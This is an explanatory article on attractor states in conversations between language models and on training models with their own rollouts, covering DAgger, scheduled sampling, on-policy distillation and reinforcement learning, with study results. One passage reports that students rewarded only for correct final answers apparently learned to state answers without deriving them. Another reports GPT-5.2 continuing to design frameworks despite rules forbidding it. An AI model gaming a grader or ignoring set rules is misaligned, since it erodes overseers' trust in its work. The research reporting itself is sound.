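Twenty turns is a short conversation for studying long-run behaviour. Kong, Lai and colleagues (*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, 2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, roles or a goal. Each copy received recent dialogue and a selection of older passages. They ran the experiment three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

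The models kept using new words, but the meaning of their text soon stopped moving away from where it began. The average cosine distance between the first 10 rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.14 further from their starting points and covered a wider range of meanings within each stretch of text.

The range of meanings within a stretch of text narrowed over time by only 0.02 on a scale that runs up to 1, so "collapse" is a strong word for it. The clearer finding is that the conversations stayed near their starting point and were less varied than human ones. That comparison favors the human conversations, though, because a forum thread brings in participants with different knowledge and news from outside.

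Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, most of them over 200 rounds. They varied the temperature, memory, prompts and number of speakers, mixed different models and injected random disturbances. None reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because passages of random words all have similar embeddings. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs differ, but only because each one repeated its own nonsense.

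A single model reading only its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the effect does not require a second model. In Llama-3-8B, the attention heads that became more active over the conversation included induction heads, the copying mechanism behind token-level loops. Even so, a classifier could identify which model had written a late passage, and the models' tones moved in different directions.

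### How open-ended conversations end

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a study on the Alignment Forum, had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 30 turns, and repeated this with many models. The system prompt described each copy as a helpful assistant, and five slightly different opening messages told the copies they could talk about anything.

Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the five openings, but the endings varied between models. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and number their versions. Grok drifted into strings of invented words. Other models said goodbye repeatedly, in some cases for 30% to 50% of the conversation, and their messages shrank from paragraphs to single punctuation marks. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck. They discussed self-awareness, agreed that they had reached a natural end and exchanged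 empty messages, until one pointed out that these had become a loop too.

Setting a topic did not always help. When the opening message asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the copies began with ordinary questions, then argued about how gyms grade their routes, and ended by sending each other the same two short sentences about grades. In another test, a long list of rules forbade GPT-5.2 to design systems, number versions or build decision trees, but by turn 22 of a free conversation it was offering a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. With both the rules and the climbing topic, it stayed on climbing in all three runs, but analysed each movement as a chain of mechanical failures.

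Pairs of different models combined their habits. Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour, wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Sonnet then said they were repeating a pattern, and Grok agreed, but the conversation still ended with both sending the same line of symbols. When one copy of a model was asked to play a human user, the subjects changed but the conversations escalated similarly. Grok's went from a spreadsheet question to capitalised celebrations of football and video games, while Claude's became a series of affectionate goodbyes.

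These accounts are based on a few runs per model and on the researchers' interpretation of those runs. All five opening messages also invited free exploration, which may favour philosophical or dreamy conversations.

### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which reports its tests of these models. When two copies of a model talked to each other, they quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence in 90–100% of conversations, according to a passage from the card that nightpool quotes in an online discussion. Kyle Fish, who ran such experiments at Anthropic, says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025) that the conversations usually move from philosophy to spirals of gratitude, then to something like bliss.

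The subject of these conversations has changed with later models. Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026). *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of that part of the card, reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The table combines its figures with one from a companion page, *Section 7*.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
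|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 may be consistent with the earlier 90–100%, since a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. Of the Mythos Preview conversations, 55% ended in loops about the conversation itself. These loops were coherent, unlike the earlier endings in emoji or bliss.

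### Do models revert to base-model behaviour?

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* sets out to test a theory that conversations between two assistants are unlike those the model saw in training, and that this unfamiliar context gradually erodes the effects of post-training. The base model's behavior would then return, including its repeated patterns and gibberish.

The first part is plausible, since assistants mostly learn from exchanges between an assistant and a person, but no published study appears to have checked it with the density measurements described earlier. In the work on the Assistant Axis, philosophical conversations about AI moved three models away from their assistant persona, which partly supports the second part. But a model could move away from that persona without losing all its later training.

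To test the second part, the study ran the same experiment on OLMo, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. The results for versions with 32 billion parameters changed considerably from stage to stage:

- After training on example answers, the copies mostly exchanged empty offers of help, often word for word. In one version, all five conversations ended in exact two-step cycles.
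- After training on preferences between answers, they wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward.
- Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had dwindled to meditative phrases such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

Token-level repetition was most common early in the first stage, when the model was closest to its base version, which fits the theory that models revert to their base model. But the repeated text consisted of safety policies, offers of help and chains of postscripts, which sound more like an assistant than a random web page. The later changes are even harder to reconcile with the theory, because versions that share a base model should end their conversations similarly if they all revert to it, yet more training changed the endings. The comparison is limited to five conversations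 per version and does not include the base model.

### Rival explanations

The OLMo results fit better with the idea that conversations amplify *trained style*. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander (2025) argues that Claude has a slight bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss, and that each reply builds on the bias in the previous one. He compares this to a program that repeatedly regenerates a picture from its own output until a faint tendency becomes a caricature. The telephone experiments show a similar accumulation in rewriting. Trained style would also explain why GPT-5.2 ended up designing frameworks even when rules forbade it, and why the favourite topic changed from one Claude model to the next. But base models also differ between generations, so the Claude comparison can't rule out reversion.

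*Mutual agreement* could supply the feedback. If each copy praises and extends what the other has said, neither redirects the conversation. This fits the spirals of gratitude and the spread of flattery between models well, but it cannot account for everything. When Kong and colleagues altered Llama-3-8B's hidden states in a way that cut its tendency to comply by 58%, the conversations levelled off as before. The single model without a partner also levelled off. However, these experiments measured range of meaning and not whether the speakers became more emotional, so agreement may still matter for the bliss state in particular.

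The simplest explanation is that the conversations have no task and no ending. Two people who had finished talking would leave, but the models have to send another message, and endless goodbyes are a reasonable response to that. This fits the farewell loops and the empty messages between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The climbing conversation shows that a topic alone does not prevent the pattern. Unlike a task, a topic has no clear point of completion. Tasks do not always prevent the pattern either. Anthropic saw the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role.

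These explanations are compatible. For example, the lack of an ending could give a trained habit time to grow, and agreement could speed it up. The evidence for trained style is the strongest so far, mainly because of the OLMo versions, but separating the causes would take experiments that change one at a time.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reversion to the base model | The model's next-token probabilities move towards those of its base model as the conversation goes on |
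| Trained style | Two assistants with different styles, trained from one base model, end in different ways that match their styles |
| Mutual agreement | Escalation stops when one speaker is trained to disagree or change the subject, with everything else the same |
| No task or ending | The loops disappear when either speaker can end the conversation, or when the task has a clear finish |

Researchers could already run the first test on open models by giving the same transcript to the finished model and its base version and comparing their probabilities turn by turn. If the finished model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.2, the difference in log probability is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are later 0.6 and 0.5, the difference is only about 0.18. A steady decline in this difference would favour reversion, but only before exact repetition begins.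 Once the text repeats word for word, both models will predict the next copy with near certainty, and the difference will vanish whatever started the loop.

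## Training models on their own rollouts

Teacher forcing doesn't train a model to continue its own text. Fine-tuning on good examples has the same limitation because, as *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it never trains the model to recover from the states its own errors lead to. Several methods address this by training on *on-policy* text, which the model generated itself. Text from people or another model is called *off-policy*.

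### DAgger

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, retrain the learner and return to step 2.

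For the self-driving car, the new data would include views from the edge of the road, each paired with the steering that brings the car back. The rounds have to repeat because retraining changes where the learner goes. In one experiment with language models, *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) found that after 40 training steps, 99% of the text beginnings sampled from the initial student had become less likely. Some decline is expected, since any model's samples favour texts it gives a high probability.

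Plain imitation controls the learner's error rate only in the expert's states, which is why its loss can grow quadratically. DAgger controls the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of these, it makes εH wrong choices on average in a run of H steps, whatever caused each one. The expected loss is then at most

u · ε · H,

where u is the most that one wrong choice can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With ε = 0.001, H = 200 and u = 5, this comes to 1 point, compared with about 20 in the worst case for plain imitation.

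The linear growth depends on u staying small. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. The learner must also achieve a low error rate in the states it visits, which may be harder than in the states the expert visits.

Log loss can avoid dependence on the horizon without on-policy training, yet on-policy methods often do better in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proposes that imperfect experts are the reason. In its theory, on-policy and off-policy learning differ sharply when the learner sees a noisy expert but has to match a clean one. For example, if an expert is right 99% of the time in any given state, fewer than 1% of its 500-step demonstrations will be free of errors.

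### Scheduled sampling

Applying DAgger to text would take a lot of human labor, because a person would have to read each flawed beginning and supply the next word. *Scheduled sampling*, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no expert. During training, it replaces some tokens of the real context with tokens sampled from the model, and does so more often as training goes on. The target is still the next token of the original text.

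When the model trains on its own samples, the next word of the real text may no longer fit as the target. If the real text is "thanks for all the fish" and the model samples "the" instead of "all", the next target is still "the", so the model learns to write "thanks for the the".

Scheduled sampling makes the training context more like the one in use but gives the model wrong answers for it, and more data does not fix this. Suppose that half of all texts are "A A" and the other half "B B", and that training replaces the first token half the time with a random A or B. When the model reads A, the second token is certain to be A if the first was real, but only 50% likely if it was a replacement. The model therefore learns to follow A with A 75% of the time, when the right figure is 100%.

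### On-policy distillation

A second language model can do the expert's job cheaply. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes its own probability for each token. *MiniLLM* (2023) is an early version. The score of a token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the score is −1.1 and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is +1.4 and training makes it more likely. Unlike in scheduled sampling, the target always depends on the text the student generated.

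A token can also do harm by leading to a bad continuation. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of assigning credit to tokens. The first credits each token with the sum of its own score and all later ones, which captures the token's consequences but also accumulates noise. In the paper's model, where the noise increases along the answer, the mean squared error in the first token's credit grows with the cube of the answer's length. The second uses only the token's own score, which is more stable but doesn't penalize an acceptable-looking token for the problems it leads to.

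### Reinforcement learning on complete answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own rollouts without a teacher. The model writes several complete answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of answers that score above the average more likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same credit.

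This directly targets task stability. An answer that contains a mistake and then repairs it gets the full score, so the model can learn to recover. Sinha and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason why thinking models did not self-condition. But the score does not show which step went wrong, and if all eight answers fail, they all get the same score.

| Method | Context in training | Target | Remaining problem |
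|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Text from people or a teacher | The next token of that text | No practice after the model's own errors |
| Scheduled sampling | Real text with some of the model's tokens | The next token of the original text | The target may not fit the context |
| DAgger | The learner's own runs | The expert's choice in each state | The expert must label every state |
| On-policy distillation | The student's own text | The teacher's probabilities | The teacher may be unreliable after the student's errors |
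| Reinforcement learning | The model's own text | A score for the complete answer | Credit is coarse, and failures alone teach nothing |

### On-policy against off-policy training

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared these methods on two small Qwen3 students with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

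| Training | Student with 0.6 billion parameters | Student with 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 23.8% | 46.7% |
| Off-policy distillation | 23.2% | 42.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 45.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8% | 50.1% |

On-policy distillation did best with both students. Reinforcement learning also used the model's own text but did slightly worse than fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, so training on rollouts was not enough by itself to beat fine-tuning. The teacher's token-by-token scores probably also helped.

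On-policy distillation does not always outperform off-policy methods. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned off-policy methods transferred the skills of several teachers about as well. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) always took the targets from the teacher and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the preceding text. On search and question-answering tasks, where the teacher remained reliable when continuing the student's text, the two worked about equally well. On AIME 2024, using the teacher's text raised accuracy from 28.3% to 36.7%.

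Few comparisons cover several output lengths. The closest one uses *excess accumulated error*, a measure from *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. This is the percentage by which the total gap between student and teacher on the student's own text exceeds the total gap on the teacher's text. If the gap averages 0.13 nats per token on the student's text and 0.10 on the teacher's, the excess is 30%.

In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked this measure as answers got longer in models that answer questions about images. They used 1,000 examples whose original answers were longer than 100 tokens. The excess was about 30% after ordinary off-policy distillation and stayed between 0 and 10% with their method. The method is only partly on-policy. The student samples four candidates for the next token after each beginning taken from real text, then learns to match the teacher's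 prediction for the token after each candidate. Training just one step away from the real text was apparently enough to remove most of the excess. But a low excess doesn't prove that a student is good, since a student that is equally far from its teacher on both kinds of text scores 0%.

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum length of rollouts in on-policy distillation. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and fell considerably at 39,000. They did not compare against an off-policy student at each length, so the results show where on-policy training stops helping but not how its advantage over off-policy training changes with length.

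### Failures that appear after training stops

Training rollouts of a given length cannot reveal failures that first occur later. *LongForcing* (2026), a study of video generation, puts this precisely. Let τ be the step at which a rollout first fails. If training uses rollouts of H₁ steps and people later use the model for H₂ steps, the share of rollouts with a failure that training never reaches is

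P(τ ≤ H₂) − P(τ ≤ H₁) = P(H₁ < τ ≤ H₂).

Suppose 5% of a model's rollouts fail within the first 1,000 tokens. Of the remaining 95%, 30% first fail between tokens 1,000 and 4,000, because the model contradicts something it wrote at the start. By token 4,000, 33.5% have failed, but training on 1,000-token rollouts includes only the early 5%. Even if training removes all of those early failures, 30% of rollouts will still fail by token 4,000, since every rollout now continues past token 1,000. A second model that behaved the same way for the first 1,000 tokens but never failed later would have the same training loss.

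Checking short windows from late in a rollout does not fully solve the problem. *LongForcing* proves that two sources can agree on every short window and still never produce the same long sequence. For example, suppose two sources each produce three coin tosses, one always with an even number of heads and the other always with an odd number. Any two neighbouring tosses can look like independent fair coins in both sources, yet no sequence of three can come from both. A teacher that reads the entire text so far can detect such differences.

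The video experiments trained models on rollouts of four lengths and tested them on longer videos. The action score measures how well an interactive video follows the user's commands.

| Training rollout | Action score, 60-second videos | Visual drift, 60-second videos (lower is better) | Overall score, 30-second videos from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 frames, about 5 seconds | 64.4 | 56.6 | 81.9 |
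| 161 frames, about 10 seconds | 56.2 | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| 241 frames, about 15 seconds | 83.4 | 43.3 | 79.2 |
| 321 frames, about 20 seconds | 88.3 | 42.4 | 82.8 |

The longest rollouts gave the best results, but doubling the length from 81 to 161 frames made all three results worse. Longer rollouts expose more failures, but training does not necessarily correct them. In the text-to-video tests, each length also had its own teacher, so length was not the only difference.

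In mathematics experiments, models trained on short rollouts seem to perform well on full-length answers. Zhang and colleagues cut training rollouts from 15,360 tokens to 1,536 and tested the student models on full answers. One student's average accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.3%, while another's rose from 73.0% to 74.1%. Training took 5 hours instead of 30 to 40. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on 2,000-token rollouts changed a model's behaviour across about 16,000 positions, and the model scored higher than it did when trained on 6,000-token rollouts (48.8 against 45.6).

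These results are consistent with the limit. Training on short rollouts gets no signal from later failures, but a habit learned early, such as how to break a problem into parts, can also prevent some of them. Training on short rollouts fails when the later steps need skills that the early steps don't. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to steer around an obstacle to a target. It succeeded 93% of the time when trained on the first 25% of each rollout, but never when trained on the first 20%.

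Lengthening the rollouts gradually kept the success rate at 100% in that task. It also cut the training time for one of the mathematics students from 30 hours to 10 with no loss of accuracy. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead varies the length at random, which saves computation but still includes some late states.

### Continuous frames and discrete tokens

Networks that simulate fluids or weather also take their own output as input. Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026), in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, distinguish a network's error in a single step from the error in its long-run behaviour. A small single-step error can cause a large long-run error. Suppose a system has two states and leaves each with probability 0.001 per step, so it spends half its time in each. A network leaves the first state with the correct probability but leaves the second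 with probability 0.003. Its single-step probabilities are off by at most 0.002, yet it spends 75% of its time in the first state.

The remedy relies on continuous states. Adding noise to the previous state and then removing it with a trained network pulls the state back towards typical ones. More noise makes the simulation more stable but loses more information about the previous state, so the method adjusts the amount of noise at each step.

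Text has no direct equivalent. *LongForcing* found that the average values of its compressed video frames shifted in consistent directions across 20 videos, but a token can't be slightly wrong the way a whole frame can, so text has no small errors to smooth away. Returning to typical text also wouldn't correct a miscount like the one Serval introduced, since the wrong number looked just as ordinary as the right one. The video results therefore support the limit on training length, which holds for any sequence, better than they support any particular repair for text.

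### Lost variety and misplaced reward

On-policy distillation can make a student less varied. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the method's objective strongly penalises text that is unlikely under the teacher but hardly penalises the student for omitting text the teacher would write. Suppose a teacher solves a problem with algebra 90% of the time and with geometry 10% of the time. A student that copies only the algebra receives a penalty of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, for the whole answer. Under log loss on the teacher's texts, the penalty would be infinite. The student's rollouts also contain no geometry for the teacher to score, so training cannot easily restore the missing method. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness if every correct answer earns the same score.

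A grader that checks only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The study of critique-guided distillation, in which student models rewrote their wrong solutions with help, provides related evidence. When the help was only the correct answer, average accuracy was 48.7%, lower than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The paper suggests that the students learned to state the answer without deriving it.

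Distillation can also fail to penalise repetition. Once a text is looping, student and teacher may both give the next repeated token a probability near 1, so its score is close to zero. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such agreement can signal corrupted text instead of success. This matters because distilled students often loop more than their teachers. Liu, Lou and colleagues propose an extra reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident. It raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.6 points, but in a loop the reward could favour another repetition.

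### Teachers on unfamiliar text

On-policy training moves part of the mismatch from the student to the teacher, which has to continue text unlike its own. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this *reversed exposure bias* in *Backtracking When It Strays*. The study of critique-guided distillation measured this bias by cutting students' solutions at different points and having the teacher finish them. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% with no student text to 29% when it continued from near the end of a wrong solution. The share of its continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

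The teacher's success rate stayed at 93% or higher throughout correct solutions, so length alone did not cause the decline. This qualifies the account by Liu, Lou and colleagues, who attribute the decline to increasingly long student text. About a third of all training tokens were at points from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time.

*Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an even steeper fall in the teacher's accuracy. When the preceding text came from the student instead of a correct solution, the share of reference tokens the teacher predicted fell from 78% to 3% in one test and from 80% to 6.5% in another. A token counts as right only if it matches the reference at the same position, so valid solutions with different wording also lower the score.

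Wang and colleagues avoid the worst text by monitoring the student's solution and returning to the last reliable point when it goes wrong. The teacher continues from there, and the training text combines the student's mistake with the teacher's correction. This improved reasoning performance by about 3% on average.

Critique-guided distillation relies on the teacher's ability to identify errors it failed to correct. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, even where its own continuations usually failed. The teacher is given the reference answer and lists the student's mistakes, and the student rewrites its solution from the last mistake onward. The teacher then scores the new text with the critique in its context, but the student trains without the critique. Average accuracy rose from 50.1% to 54.7% for the larger student. The method needs reference answers, so it suits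 mathematics better than open-ended writing.

The same study also tested recovery directly by having the students from ordinary and critique-guided distillation complete identical partial solutions to problems outside the training data. Their average success rates were the same when the partial solutions were correct. When they were wrong, the critique-guided student succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often on average, and about 4 points more often when given most of a wrong solution.
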